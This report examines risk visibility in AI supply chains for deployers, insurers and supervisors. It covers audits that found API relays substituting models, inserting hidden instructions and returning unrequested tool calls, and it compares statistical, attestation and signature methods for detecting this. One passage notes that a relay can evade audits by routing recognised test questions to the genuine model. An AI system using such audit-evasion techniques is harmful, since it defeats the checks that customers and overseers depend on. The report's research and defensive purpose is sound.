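# What insurers, investors and customers can see of AI risk behind API and fine-tuning intermediaries

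## The parties between a model developer and those who carry the risk

An AI model is a large file of numbers, produced by training on data, that turns an input such as a customer's letter into an output such as a summary or a draft reply. Training a capable model is expensive, so most organisations use one that somebody else trained, and many reach it through other companies. Those companies host the model, retrain it, filter its inputs and outputs, or build it into software. Researchers call this network an AI supply chain. A company is "upstream" of another if it supplies something the other's AI work depends on, and the company that receives it is "downstream".

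*Allocating accountability in AI supply chains* (Brown, 2023) described three simple forms of supply chain for UK policymakers. A company builds the system itself, builds on another company's API (application programming interface, through which one program sends requests to a model run by someone else), or has a supplier build or adapt a system for it. Brown warned that a small firm at the customer's end of the chain might lack the power or the access to deal with every risk in what it sold. These supply chains now form a large network. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) extracted relationships between about 9,700 organisations from more than 13,000 public documents. About four-fifths of those relationships appeared in only one document each, and private deals appeared in none, so the map omits much that a lender or an insurer would want to see.

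Some of the clearest figures on what buyers understand come from finance. In October 2026 the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervise UK financial firms, published a survey with 196 respondents. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), outside suppliers provided 39% of the AI systems that firms reported and 53% of those with high materiality (the most important to the business). Deep technical understanding was something 77% of firms relied on for systems built in-house, compared with 24% for bought systems, where most firms relied on the vendor's assurances and contract terms. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) cautions that the detailed findings mostly rest on 105 fuller responses and describe the participants, not the sector. Even so, the mix of respondents is unlikely to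 explain a gap that wide.

### The layers

The model developer, such as OpenAI or Anthropic in the United States or Moonshot AI in China, trains the original model. Some developers keep the model on servers they control and sell access through an API. Others release open-weight models, publishing the weights (the numbers that make up the model) so that anyone can download and run a copy.

Cloud platforms such as Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud rent out the computers that models run on, and many also sell access to other companies' models. In the data that Cen and colleagues collected, ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, uses OpenAI's models through a Microsoft Azure licence. An API relay is a looser arrangement in which a third-party service receives a request, forwards it to a model of its choice and returns the answer. This leaves room for model substitution, where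 the relay serves a different model from the one the customer named and paid for. Gateway software routes requests in a similar way, but within the customer's own systems. A company installs a program such as LiteLLM, connects it to several model providers, and sets rules for where each request goes and what happens when a provider does not respond.

Fine-tuning means training an existing model, the base model, further to change its behaviour or suit it to a task. Fine-tuning services do this for customers and often host the result. A software vendor then builds a model into a product, and the deployer uses that product in its own business and is responsible for the results. Few chains contain every layer, and one company can fill several roles. Amazon, for example, trains models, runs a cloud platform, and in 2023 agreed to invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic.

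*Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Struckman and colleagues, 2025) sorts the participants more broadly into six roles: infrastructure providers, data providers, model providers, intermediaries, user-facing companies, and users and consumers. Relays and fine-tuning services are intermediaries, which typically have no contact with the end user. This partly explains why a deployer may never have heard of them. The typology places regulators outside the chain, as bodies that may study or intervene in it. Cen and colleagues also include public bodies and providers of capital, but neither account gives insurers a separate role.

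### Risk carriers and what they need to know

A risk carrier is a party that loses money if an AI system fails, and the deployer is usually the nearest one. An insurer takes on part of the deployer's loss in return for a premium. A reinsurer insures the insurer, and its main worry is accumulation, meaning many insured losses that a single event could trigger. Lenders lose money if the failure leaves a borrower unable to repay, and investors lose money if it lowers the company's value. Financial supervisors oversee the soundness of individual firms and watch for trouble that could spread between them, though they have no such financial stake themselves. Gambacorta and Shreeti, economists at the Bank for International Settlements, warn that reliance on the same models and data could lead financial firms to behave alike in a crisis and so make it worse.

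Five questions cover what these parties need to know, though the last matters far more to some of them than to others:

1. Which model is in use? Without a name, nobody can connect the product to a known fault or a reported incident.
2. In what version and state of modification? Fine-tuning, compression and silent updates can all change how a model behaves under the same name.
3. What testing did it undergo, and in which form? Results for a base model may not hold for its descendants.
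4. What stops if it fails? The answer depends on the business process and on whether any fallback is truly separate.
5. Who else relies on it? A deployer can live without knowing this; a reinsurer or a supervisor cannot.

Contracts vary, but the usual position of each party is roughly as follows.

| Party | Normally sees | Can ask for by contract | Usually cannot learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Use by its direct API customers | Customers' identity and purpose; limits on resale | Who runs a downloaded copy; which deployers sit behind a relay |
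| Cloud platform | Customers' accounts and computing use | Documentation for the models it resells | Which business process depends on a model |
| API relay | Requests, answers and the model it called | Service terms from its own supplier | What the answers are for |
| Company running gateway software | Model names requested, errors, switches to a fallback | Version commitments from each provider | Whether the named model produced the answer |
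| Fine-tuning service | Base model, added training data, its own tests | The customer's intended use and test cases | The base model's full training history |
| Software vendor | The name of the rented model, its outputs, its own logs | Base model, version, notice of changes | Suppliers that its suppliers do not disclose |
| Deployer | The product's outputs and the vendor's assurances | Model name, audit rights, incident notices, key subcontractors | Who else depends on the same model |
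| Insurer or reinsurer | Answers on application forms, claims, portfolio data | Disclosures by the policyholder or client insurer | Models shared by clients of different vendors |
| Lender or investor | Accounts, filings, management's answers | Reporting duties in a loan or investment agreement | The models beneath the vendors' names |
| Financial supervisor | Registers, incident reports, survey returns | Access rights that firms write into supplier contracts, alongside its legal powers | Suppliers that the firms have not identified |

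### A bank's complaints tool

Suppose a bank buys a tool that reads customers' complaints, sorts them by subject and urgency, and drafts replies for an employee to check. The vendor trains no models. It rents one from a hosting service, which downloaded an open-weight model and fine-tuned it on old complaint letters. When the hosting service is slow or down, the vendor's gateway software sends requests to an API relay, through which the vendor has paid for a well-known commercial model. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026) uses a similar customer-service chatbot to make the point that each party can typically see and control only the components it manages.

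Information starts to be lost when the hosting service downloads the model. The open-weight developer published test results for the model it released, but the hosting service has since retrained that model and perhaps compressed it to reduce running costs, so the results do not describe the version the bank uses. The developer also does not know that this version exists. If it discovers a fault, it can only publish a warning and hope that the hosting service reads it.

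The vendor sees a label chosen by the hosting service, such as "complaints-v3", and the text that comes back, and it can learn little more by inspecting them. *AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen and colleagues, 2025) compares the components of a fine-tuned model to the ingredients of a blended soup, which are hard to work out from the result. If the hosting service replaces the base model but keeps the label, the vendor may notice only that the drafts read differently. Open weights help little because the software and infrastructure around an open model can remain a black box, as Neumann and Singh point out.

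On the fallback route, the vendor requests a particular model, but only the relay knows which model it called. If the relay called the commercial developer's model, the developer sees the relay's account and has no reason to suspect that a bank is involved.

The bank sees sorted complaints and draft replies. Before buying the tool, it tried it on a sample of old letters, on a quiet day when every request went to the hosted model, so nobody at the bank has tested the fallback. The bank cannot tell which model wrote a bad reply unless the vendor logs the route of each request and shares the log. It knows that complaints handling would stop if the tool failed, but it may misjudge how likely that is. The hosting service and the relay could run on the same cloud platform, and one outage would then disable both the main route and the fallback.

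The insurer sees only a line on a form stating that the bank uses an AI product for complaints and naming the vendor. Lenders and shareholders may get less. A second bank names a different vendor, but both vendors rent from the same hosting service. A failure at that service could affect both banks at once, and the insurer has no document that connects them.

### How far a contract reaches

The bank can make demands of the vendor under their contract, but it has no agreement with the hosting service or the relay. Each is a fourth party to the bank, meaning a supplier of its supplier, and bank supervisors use the term "nth party" for every supplier from the fourth party onward. The Basel Committee sets global standards for banking supervision. Its guidance for large international banks, *Principles for the sound management of third-party risk* (2025), handles nth parties separately because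 banks have no direct relationship with them.

As a remedy, the principles recommend that if a service is critical, the vendor's obligations to the bank should be repeated, where relevant, in the contracts of the nth parties essential to delivering it. The bank should also have the right to get information about those parties, to audit them, and to be told about incidents and changes. It should list these parties in a register that supervisors can ask to see.

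For the complaints tool, this could fail in several ways. The bank may not class the tool as critical, in which case the stronger terms would not apply. A small vendor is unlikely to get a bank's audit rights into a large developer's standard terms, and Hopkins and colleagues note in their stakeholder study that model providers can impose non-negotiable terms that disclaim responsibility. The open-weight model came with a licence but no service agreement to which the bank's requirements could be added. Even a well-kept register might not help much, because a model's name and version are not among the Basel Committee's examples of what an entry should hold, which include criticality, ease of substitution, backup providers and the location of data. The EU's AI Act supplies some of what contracts miss by requiring developers of general-purpose models to inform the companies that build on them,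 but *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) finds that gaps can still arise.

### Not knowing a risk and not controlling it

Some of the bank's problems come from a lack of control, and more information would not solve them. In *AI Supply Chains*, Hopkins and colleagues formally separate limits on information from limits on control. They represent a supply chain as a graph in which each component *v*, a model or a dataset, has parents that feed directly into it and ancestors further back. A party that knows the graph only up to *m* steps back cannot see how the ancestors beyond that point interact; these are "hidden interactions". The process that turns the parents into *v*, such as the hosting service's fine-tuning, is *h_v*. Control is "dispersed" if some change to the ancestors within *m* steps alters *v* in a way that no choice of *h_v* can undo. A party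 can then be unable to reverse the change even if it knows everything about it.

The bank can lack visibility without lacking control, or the reverse. If the vendor announces that the hosted model will disappear in thirty days, the bank knows about the change but can do little except look for another product. The bank might be able to have the fallback route turned off with one email, but it doesn't know the route exists. Financial firms report both problems. The *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026), from a group co-chaired by the Bank of England and the FCA, record limited visibility over model design, performance changes and update schedules, and limited control over changes that vendors make, often at short notice.

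Disclosure can remove only some of a user's ignorance about risk. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives three reasons why a regulated user may not know about a risk. A supplier may keep its knowledge to itself, probably for commercial reasons; it may not realise that it has created a risk; or the risk may come from the way several suppliers' technologies interact and appear only in use. A duty to report can only make a supplier disclose what it already knows. To find the risks that come from interactions, somebody has to test the assembled product.

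A firm that lacks control needs other safeguards, chiefly a workable exit plan. The FCA expects firms to keep fallback options and to understand their reliance on a single model, according to The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026). Yet Lewis Silkin reports that only a minority of surveyed firms had tested exit plans, even though many rated their cloud suppliers as both highly critical and hard to replace. Insurers and lenders, unlike the bank, control nothing in the chain. They can set a price, attach conditions or decline, and they need good information to make any of those decisions well.

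The same distinction affects what happens after a loss. The stakeholder study by Hopkins and colleagues distinguishes four forms of redress: recourse stops the harm, repair corrects it, reparation compensates for it, and prevention keeps it from happening. Each requires consensus, meaning that the necessary parties agree or have no choice, and achievability, meaning that the remedy is technically and legally possible. In the study's hypothetical case, a hospital uses one company's model to transcribe doctors' dictation into patient records and another company's model to predict sepsis from those records. An update improves the transcription overall but makes it worse on a few medical terms for doctors with certain accents. The sepsis predictions deteriorate and hospitals drop the sepsis product, whose maker may not know that the transcription company exists. A hospital can switch to a rival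 sepsis model, but the switch may not help if the rival relies on the same transcripts.

The bank could stop the harm by switching off its complaints tool, even if it knew almost nothing about the cause. To repair the tool, someone has to find out which model produced the bad replies and what had changed. Compensation requires proof of who made the change, and a contract or legal rule to claim under. An insurer that pays the bank's claim and then tries to recover the money from the responsible supplier needs the same proof, and will have to start from whatever logs the bank and its vendor kept.

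## API relays that may not deliver the named model

The vendor of the bank's complaints tool used an API relay as its fallback, and only the relay's operator knew which model it called. Researchers have bought access from real relays and compared the answers with those from developers' official APIs. Many relays gave noticeably worse answers. It is harder to show that a different model wrote them, and impossible to be certain from the text alone.

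### What a relay can read and change

To use a relay, a customer opens an account, receives a key, and points its software at the relay's address instead of the developer's. Each request includes the model's name, the text to process, any standing instructions, and settings such as whether the model may use tools (functions like web search that the customer's software runs when the model calls them). The relay checks the key and forwards the request through one of its own accounts with a developer or another supplier. The answer comes back with a count of tokens, the word fragments developers use to set prices.

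*The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that the customer's encrypted connection ends at the relay, which decrypts the request and opens a second encrypted connection to its supplier. Someone listening on the network cannot read the exchange, but the relay can. It can keep a copy, add instructions, ask for a cheaper model or edit the reply, and the customer cannot tell from outside whether the reply is exactly what the supplier sent. The relay also controls the field in the reply that names the model. Some relays have tampered with what their customers receive. A company's own gateway software handles the same readable text, so a compromise there, as with LiteLLM, is serious for similar reasons.

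### Documented and undocumented resale

Plenty of resale is open and legitimate. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by researchers at the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security in Germany, distinguishes open services from what it calls shadow APIs. An outsider can mostly tell them apart without any technical test. Open services, such as Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service and the routing platform OpenRouter, publish where their requests go and have an identifiable company behind them, with terms of service and invoices. A shadow API sells access to closed models on its own credentials, does not document its suppliers, and works around the developers' regional restrictions.

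This undocumented market is large. Markovic (2026), in *80,000 relay servers help users in China*, reported on relays that help users there bypass American developers' regional bans, though the figure counts servers rather than businesses. Qian (2026), in *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China*, found access to Anthropic's models selling for as little as 10% of the official price. The buyers included professors, students, tech workers and hobbyists, and Qian warned that the logs of their requests may also be for sale.

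Zhang and colleagues identified 17 shadow APIs, 15 of which were run by individuals who were not transparent about their identity. Only one service had a valid corporate registration, and four had closed by the time they wrote up their results. A deployer that lost money through one of these services would struggle to find anyone to claim against, and so would its insurer. A bank is unlikely to sign up with such a service knowingly, but a small software vendor under pressure to cut costs might. Nobody has measured how often that happens. The best evidence of use comes from academic research, because researchers often publish code that shows which address they called.

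### The CISPA audit

Zhang and colleagues started with that code. Among papers with published code from two 2024 conferences, they found 92 projects that used a language-model API, and 21 of those called at least one shadow API. They then searched the code-sharing site GitHub for other projects that called the same addresses, and repeated the search until no new services appeared. In total, they found 17 services used in 187 papers, 116 of which had passed peer review.

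The researchers audited three of the services in depth between September and December 2025, choosing them for their popularity, accessibility and range of models. Each service sold the same eight models from OpenAI, Google and the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Counting each model sold by each service as one endpoint, the audit covered 24 endpoints. They put identical questions to each endpoint and to the model's official API, and averaged the results of three runs.

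The worst results were in medicine and law. Google's Gemini-2.5-flash correctly answered 83.82% of medical licensing exam questions through the official API, but about 37% through the relays. On a legal test, its accuracy fell by more than 40 percentage points at all three relays. In tests of how readily models comply with harmful requests, some endpoints appeared safer than the official service and others less safe. A vendor that runs its safety tests through a relay may therefore learn little about the model named in its report.

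The researchers used fingerprinting to identify the models behind the endpoints. Language models have patterns of wording and judgement that persist across topics. A program called LLMmap sends a set of chosen questions, converts the answers into a point in a mathematical space, and measures how far that point is from those of known models. The nearest model is the most likely match. For 11 of the 24 endpoints (45.83%), the nearest model was not the one being sold. Another three matched the right model but were unusually far from it.

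Errors in the method probably cannot explain a failure rate that high. On six test endpoints that the researchers built, LLMmap wrongly flagged endpoints serving the named model 3% of the time and missed substitutions 5% of the time. With a 3% error rate, 24 such endpoints would produce fewer than one false failure on average. But only three of the six test endpoints served the named model, so the test is weak evidence about the method's accuracy on other models. In four of the eleven failures, LLMmap identified a model from the same developer that was newer or larger than the one sold. The relays may have found the better model easier to supply, or LLMmap may have confused closely related models.

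A mismatch does not reliably identify the substitute, because LLMmap can only name models in its database. At two relays, the endpoint sold as OpenAI's GPT-5 most closely matched GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model. But these endpoints scored only 2 to 8 points below the official GPT-5 on a hard mathematics competition, where a model that small should do far worse. The relays may have been using a stronger model that was missing from the database.

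A fingerprint match does not guarantee that a model will perform as expected. Gemini-2.5-flash, whose medical score had collapsed, matched the expected fingerprint at all three relays. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the relays served the real model with its reasoning switched off or sharply reduced to save money, though they could not confirm this. A deployer could therefore correctly identify the model in use and still have a product that gets most medical questions wrong. Tests on the deployer's own task would catch this. Fingerprinting is also unsuited to tracing a fine-tuned model to its base, a problem that Cursor's Composer 2 raises.

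The three relays agreed with the official Gemini-2.5-flash on almost exactly the same share of medical questions, between 49.57% and 49.65%. The researchers could not establish why. A common supplier or a common default setting would explain it. The default setting could come from shared software, since 11 of the 17 services ran on open-source redistribution software, mostly one program and its derivative. In either case, customers of three apparently separate relays would be exposed to the same fault, which matters more to an insurer than to a single customer.

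### Twenty relays in October 2026

A newer study measured more relays, and measured most of them twice. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *What the Middleman Delivers*, tested 20 relays selling OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 or both. The researchers, at Queen's University in Canada, chose ten relays that undercut the official price and ten that matched or exceeded it. Their audit is a good example of how to compare a relay with an official reference:

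1. They wrote 96 candidate questions and tried them on the two official models and three cheaper ones. For each official model they kept 25 questions that it usually answered correctly and at least two of the cheaper models usually got wrong.
2. They put each question to the relay five times and to the official API five times, with matching settings, for up to 125 answers on each side.
3. They scored the answers, with human reviewers who did not know which service had produced which, and calculated the difference between the two success rates.
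4. They used Fisher's exact test to work out how often chance alone would produce a difference at least that large, and corrected for having run many such tests.
5. They flagged a relay's version of a model if the corrected probability was below 5%, or below 15% when the gap was at least 20 percentage points.

The model that one cheap relay offered as Claude Opus 5 answered 88 of 125 questions correctly, compared with 124 through the official API. Chance cannot plausibly explain that gap of 28.8 percentage points. A different model could explain it, but so could changed instructions or settings. Wu and colleagues therefore call it "behavioral inconsistency" and do not attribute it to a particular cause.

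They flagged seven of the ten low-price relays for at least one model, and two of the other ten. If price made no difference, a split at least this uneven would still turn up about 7% of the time (p = 0.07), which misses the usual 5% standard. The sample was also not random. The CISPA audit found no link between price and lost accuracy across its 24 endpoints, but 24 is too few to rule one out. I would not rely on price alone to judge whether a relay delivers the named model.

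The second round, 11 to 18 days later, covered 35 combinations of relay and model. Nine were flagged in both rounds and 19 in neither. Of the other seven, five lost a flag and two gained one. (Six changed status, not seven, if both rounds use the same statistical correction.) Some of these changes were small movements around the threshold, but one was large. A relay charging the official price for GPT-6 Astra had matched the official model in early October, but scored about 25 points lower on 20 October. Some of its answers stated that the 2025 Nobel Prize in Literature had not yet been awarded, while other attempts at the same questions were correct. This would fit the relay sending part of its traffic to an older model. A vendor that tested the relay in early October, before signing a contract, would have found nothing wrong.

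Four relays in the study returned tool calls, which are requests for the customer's software to run a function, although the researchers had explicitly switched tools off. One relay returned 24 of the 30 calls, and none recurred in the second round. The researchers' software ignored the calls, but a product that runs tool calls automatically might have taken an action that its owner had forbidden. The safeguard therefore has to be in the customer's own software. The researchers found no confirmed malicious additions in 3,332 responses to harmless coding and set-up requests, but they did not test long conversations or working agents.

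For identical requests, five relays reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official API did. On one question, the official count was 36 tokens and two relays reported 4,416. Either a long block of hidden instructions or false accounting would explain the surplus. If the instructions exist, the customer is using a modified product without knowing it. The researchers could reconcile charges with account balances at six relays. Only one of these was among the five with a large surplus, and it billed for the extra tokens. On the 36-token question, three relays reported exactly 4,224 cached tokens, which again hints that relays with different names share a supplier or set-up.

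### Why partial substitution is hard to detect

A relay that replaces every answer with a much weaker model is fairly easy to catch. A relay that replaces one answer in ten saves less money and is far harder to detect. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, describe the result as a mixture. If *ε* is the fraction of requests that go to the substitute, then the distribution of answers the customer receives is

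*P*(received) = (1 − *ε*) × *P*(named model) + *ε* × *P*(substitute)

As *ε* shrinks, the mixture comes closer to what an honest relay would deliver.

Suppose a customer collects 200 answers, the named model is right 95% of the time, and the substitute is right 75% of the time. With 10% substitution, about 20 answers come from the substitute, though the number will usually vary between 12 and 28 by chance. The substitute gets about 15 of those 20 right, where the named model would have got 19. Substituting a tenth of the answers therefore lowers expected accuracy by only two percentage points, from 95% (190 correct answers) to 93% (186).

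Chance can easily hide a gap of four answers. On 200 such questions, the score of a relay that delivers the named model has a standard deviation of about three answers. The official reference score varies too, so the difference between them has a standard deviation of between four and five. To detect the two-percentage-point drop four times out of five, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, the customer would need roughly 2,200 answers from the relay and as many from the official reference. If the relay substituted another model half as often, the customer would need nearly four times as many answers.

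Better questions help a great deal. If the substitute got only 10% of them right, accuracy would fall by 8.5 points, or 17 answers in 200. This is why Wu and colleagues selected questions that cheaper models tend to miss. They then simulated relays by mixing official and substitute answers, and counted how often their test raised a flag at each rate of substitution:

| Model sold | Cheaper substitute | 10% replaced | 25% replaced | 50% replaced | All replaced |
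|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 94.1% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5 | GPT-6 Luna | 2.1% | 54.2% | 99.5% | 100% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 47.1% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Luna | 0.0% | 4.0% | 77.7% | 100% |

GPT-6 Luna is a cheaper model in the same family as Astra, and its knowledge is more recent, so questions about recent events do not reveal the substitution. A relay could replace a quarter of Astra's answers with Luna's and nearly always pass the test. The true detection rates are probably lower than those reported, because the researchers chose the questions using answers from the same substitute models.

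An audit that compares whole texts instead of counting correct answers can still miss a substituted model. Cai and colleagues tested a method that checks whether two collections of text come from the same distribution. The method did no better than chance when a compressed copy of the model supplied 20% of the answers. A relay that recognises an audit's questions can also pass the audit by sending them to the genuine model.

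Asking an endpoint for random numbers or strings is one way to get more information from each answer, because models have strong and distinctive biases in the random output they produce. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) presents IRIS, an audit that makes such requests repeatedly. IRIS can also estimate the fraction of requests sent to a different model, which tells a customer more than a pass or fail. When 30% of requests were substituted, IRIS detected it 85% of the time on average, with false alarms under 2%. These figures cover only pairs of models different enough to pass a preliminary check.

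Long conversations also make testing harder, because a model's habits change with what came before. In *Contagious Fingerprints* (Tian, 2026), the open-weight model Gemma-3-27B answered a request for a random digit with 3 in 94% of fresh conversations, and with 7 in 77% of long ones. A test calibrated on fresh conversations wrongly flagged it as a substitute every time. Tian also found that earlier turns can hide a real substitution. When a DeepSeek model took over a conversation that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet had begun, it picked up Sonnet's style, and the share of substitutions that a text classifier caught fell from 97% to 72%.

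Tian's test, LINEUP, sends the same conversation to the official model several times and ranks the relay's reply among the official ones by how typical it is. With four official replies, an honest relay's reply should be the least typical of the five only one time in five. A single low rank is therefore not proof of substitution, but four in a row would happen by chance only once in 625 tries, so the test combines ranks over several turns. On two closed models, it wrongly flagged 5.6% of honest sessions and caught 81% of those with a substitute after four turns. For Claude Sonnet, this cost about 45 cents in official calls. The substitute wrote every audited turn in those sessions, so the 81% figure is weak evidence of how well the test would catch occasional substitution.

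### API-TAIL and its limits

The strongest published results on low rates of substitution come from *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, October 2026), a paper from the company TokenRhythm Technologies. It starts from the problem that honest providers run the same model differently. They choose different temperatures (a setting that controls how varied the wording is), penalise repetition to different degrees, and add default instructions. A test must tolerate some of these differences to avoid false alarms, but if it tolerates them all, it tends to miss real substitution.

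API-TAIL uses the fact that an honest provider's settings affect the whole batch of answers, while substitution puts a few odd answers among many normal ones. The auditor runs its own copy of the named model and calculates how surprising each returned answer is to it:

*z* = Σ(*s* − *H*) / √(Σ*σ*²)

For each token, *s* measures how improbable the token is under the named model (the negative logarithm of its probability), *H* is the expected value of *s* at that point under the same model, and *σ*² is the variance of *s*. The sums run over all the tokens in the answer. An answer that the named model wrote should have a *z* near zero. The auditor first adjusts the assumed temperature until the scores of the whole batch centre on zero, which corrects for most of the provider's harmless choices. It then counts the answers with a *z* above 3 and compares that count with the counts from 16 to 19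 legitimate configurations.

In one of the four test set-ups, which used ordinary-length answers from the open-weight model Qwen3.8-27B, the alarm went off when six answers in 200 were unusual for the named model. In the worked example above, about 20 answers came from the substitute, so only a minority of them need to be unusual to set off the alarm, whether or not they are correct.

The false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% at each of the 26 endpoints that the researchers had classed as honest. With 10% substitution and 200 requests, API-TAIL caught at least 69% of cases in 13 of 16 combinations of substitute and set-up, and the median was 99%. Adapted versions of two older tests caught none in the set-ups where the researchers could compare them. An audit cost less than 16 cents in API charges and took a few minutes on one graphics processor.

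When the substitute was the previous release of the same model, running on its developer's own platform, API-TAIL detected at most 7% of cases on ordinary-length answers, even when a quarter of the answers were replaced and the test used 400 requests. An alarm also doesn't always mean substitution. One provider openly adds its own instructions to every request, and the test flagged it in 79% to 99% of audits.

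The larger limitation for many business customers is that API-TAIL requires the auditor to have the model's weights. It works for open-weight models such as Qwen and Gemma, but it cannot check a relay that sells GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5, because OpenAI and Anthropic do not release those weights. For closed models, auditors must rely on methods such as LINEUP and Wu and colleagues' comparison, which need official access and are worse at detecting occasional substitution.

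All these tests also require an account with the relay, which the complaints tool's vendor has but the bank and its insurer do not. The bank could send test questions through the finished product, but the vendor's instructions would also affect the answers. In practice, the bank would have to ask the vendor to run the audit regularly and share the results.

### Attestation and signed responses

Cryptography can provide direct evidence, whereas statistical tests give only a probability. One method, attestation, uses an area of a processor that even the machine's owner cannot read or alter. When software loads into this area, the hardware calculates a hash, a short code that changes if any part of the software changes. The hardware then signs the hash with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer. A customer checks the signature and compares the hash with the expected one. What attestation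 proves depends on which machine performs it.

If the company that runs the model uses attestation, the customer can learn that particular software and weights produced the answers. Cai and colleagues consider this the most robust defence against substitution. The slowdown seems modest, with throughput falling by less than 3% on a small model handling 64 requests at once. But the company running the model must agree to use attestation, and someone must publish the hash of the genuine weights, which only the developer can do for a closed model.

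A relay can instead attest its own forwarding software, without the developer's help. Xie and colleagues built such a relay, AEGIS, which handles readable text only inside the sealed area. The customer's software sends nothing until it has verified the hash. The relay's operator can then neither read nor change the exchange, and the text can go only to destinations written into the verified code. This added about six milliseconds per request. The method requires a willing relay operator and a small program on the customer's side, and it assumes that the developer serves the model it names. Attestation shows only which code ran, so somebody still has to inspect that code and confirm that it is harmless.

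*AEX* (Guan, 2026) proposes that the service answering a request sign a hash of the request together with a hash of the answer. The customer recalculates both hashes, which will not match the signed ones if a relay has added hidden instructions or edited the answer. Honest intermediaries sometimes alter requests, for instance to remove personal data, so the design lets them attach a signed receipt for each change. A relay that passed off another model's answer as GPT-6 Astra's could not produce OpenAI's signature for it.

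A signature shows only that the signer vouches for this answer to this request. It does not prove which weights ran or that the signer added no hidden instructions, and a signature from the relay alone would add no evidence beyond the relay's own claim. Wu and colleagues point out that a signed token count may still be wrong. AEX also needs cooperation from more parties than an attested relay does. The developer has to sign, every intermediary that changes something has to issue a receipt, and the customer has to check the signatures and receipts. Guan has built a prototype and tested it in simulation.

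Signatures would let an insurer check whether the particular reply that caused a loss came from the named developer. The audits described here cannot show this, because they apply statistical tests to batches of answers. If the complaints tool's vendor had stored a developer's signature with each draft, the insurer could tell which replies came from that developer's service, and so whom to pursue first to recover its money.

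## Cursor's Composer 2 and what fine-tuning changes

A developer's signature could show whose service produced a reply, but many vendors sell a model they have retrained and renamed. On 19 March 2026 Anysphere, the San Francisco company behind the coding tool Cursor, launched its Composer 2 model without naming the base model. A user discovered the base model's name within hours, but only because Cursor had left it readable.

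### The launch and the model identifier

Cursor is a programming tool whose Composer models work as agents, reading files, running commands and editing code over many steps. According to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026), the launch post described Composer 2 as "frontier-level" at coding and gave its price and test scores. The post attributed the improvement to Cursor's first run of continued pretraining, which is further training of an existing model on a large body of text or code. A specialist could infer that Composer 2 was built on an earlier model, but not whose model it was.

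A user known as Fynn sent Cursor's requests through a proxy, in this case a program on Fynn's own computer that recorded them. One request contained this identifier:

`accounts/anysphere/models/kimi-k2p5-rl-0317-s515-fast`

The middle part refers to Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model that Moonshot AI had released in January. "rl" stands for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever scored well. VentureBeat reported that the previous model, Composer 1.5, had blocked this kind of interception, and that Cursor soon blocked it again.

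A label like this is easy to change, and Fynn advised Cursor to do so. If the label had been neutral, like "complaints-v3" in the bank's tool, the same trick would have revealed nothing. Cursor's own confirmation settled the matter, in posts reproduced by Çelebi (2026) in *Cursor admits Composer 2 based on Moonshot AI's Kimi 2.5*. Lee Robinson, Cursor's vice president of developer education, wrote on 20 March that Composer 2 had started from an open-source base, which accounted for about a quarter of the computing used for the final model. Co-founder Aman Sanger called the omission "a miss" and promised to do better with the next model.

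### Fireworks' role and the Kimi licence

Moonshot responded by congratulating Cursor. Its post, which Willison (2026) reproduced, said that Cursor used Kimi K2.5 through the hosting company Fireworks AI under an authorised commercial partnership. A business that bought Cursor therefore also relied on at least two other suppliers, Moonshot and Fireworks AI.

Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), which appeared later that month, explains part of what Fireworks did. Cursor first continued Kimi K2.5's pretraining, mostly on code. During the reinforcement learning that followed, Fireworks ran the current version of the model on coding tasks. Cursor's system scored the attempts, adjusted the weights and uploaded the changes to shared storage, and Fireworks' servers used them to rebuild the updated model. These servers were in the United States and Europe. An open-weight model runs without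 contacting its developer, so using Kimi as the base would not by itself send a customer's code to Moonshot. Cursor and its hosting suppliers determined where the code went.

It is unclear how much Moonshot knew beforehand. In *Cursor dodged the huge bullet about Kimi K2.5*, the blogger deepakness suggested that people at Kimi had been unaware of the arrangement, citing critical posts that had since been deleted. This is one outsider's reading of those posts, though open-weight developers are often unaware of such arrangements.

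Kimi K2.5 came with a modified version of the MIT licence, a short and permissive software licence. The added clause, which Willison (2026) quoted in January, requires any commercial product or service with more than 100 million monthly users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue to display "Kimi K2.5" prominently in its interface. Çelebi put Cursor's reported revenue above $2 billion a year, or roughly $167 million a month, about eight times the revenue threshold. The clause also covers derivative works, so further training does not by itself remove the duty.

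Cursor answered that it followed the licence through its partner. That is plausible, because a copyright holder can grant one customer different terms than it offers the public, and Moonshot publicly called the arrangement authorised. But VentureBeat thought Cursor might not have met the attribution requirement at first. The agreements between Moonshot, Fireworks and Cursor would show whether the requirement still applied. Cursor's customers were not party to the agreement between Moonshot and Fireworks and had only the companies' statements to go on.

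Moonshot changed its terms with Kimi K3 in July 2026. According to *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (Willison, 2026), companies that sell access to hosted models must now sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially if their group revenue exceeds $20 million over twelve months. Moonshot will therefore know which large companies host K3. Unless the agreements also require reporting, it may still not know which of those companies' customers have retrained the model.

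### How different Composer 2 was from its base

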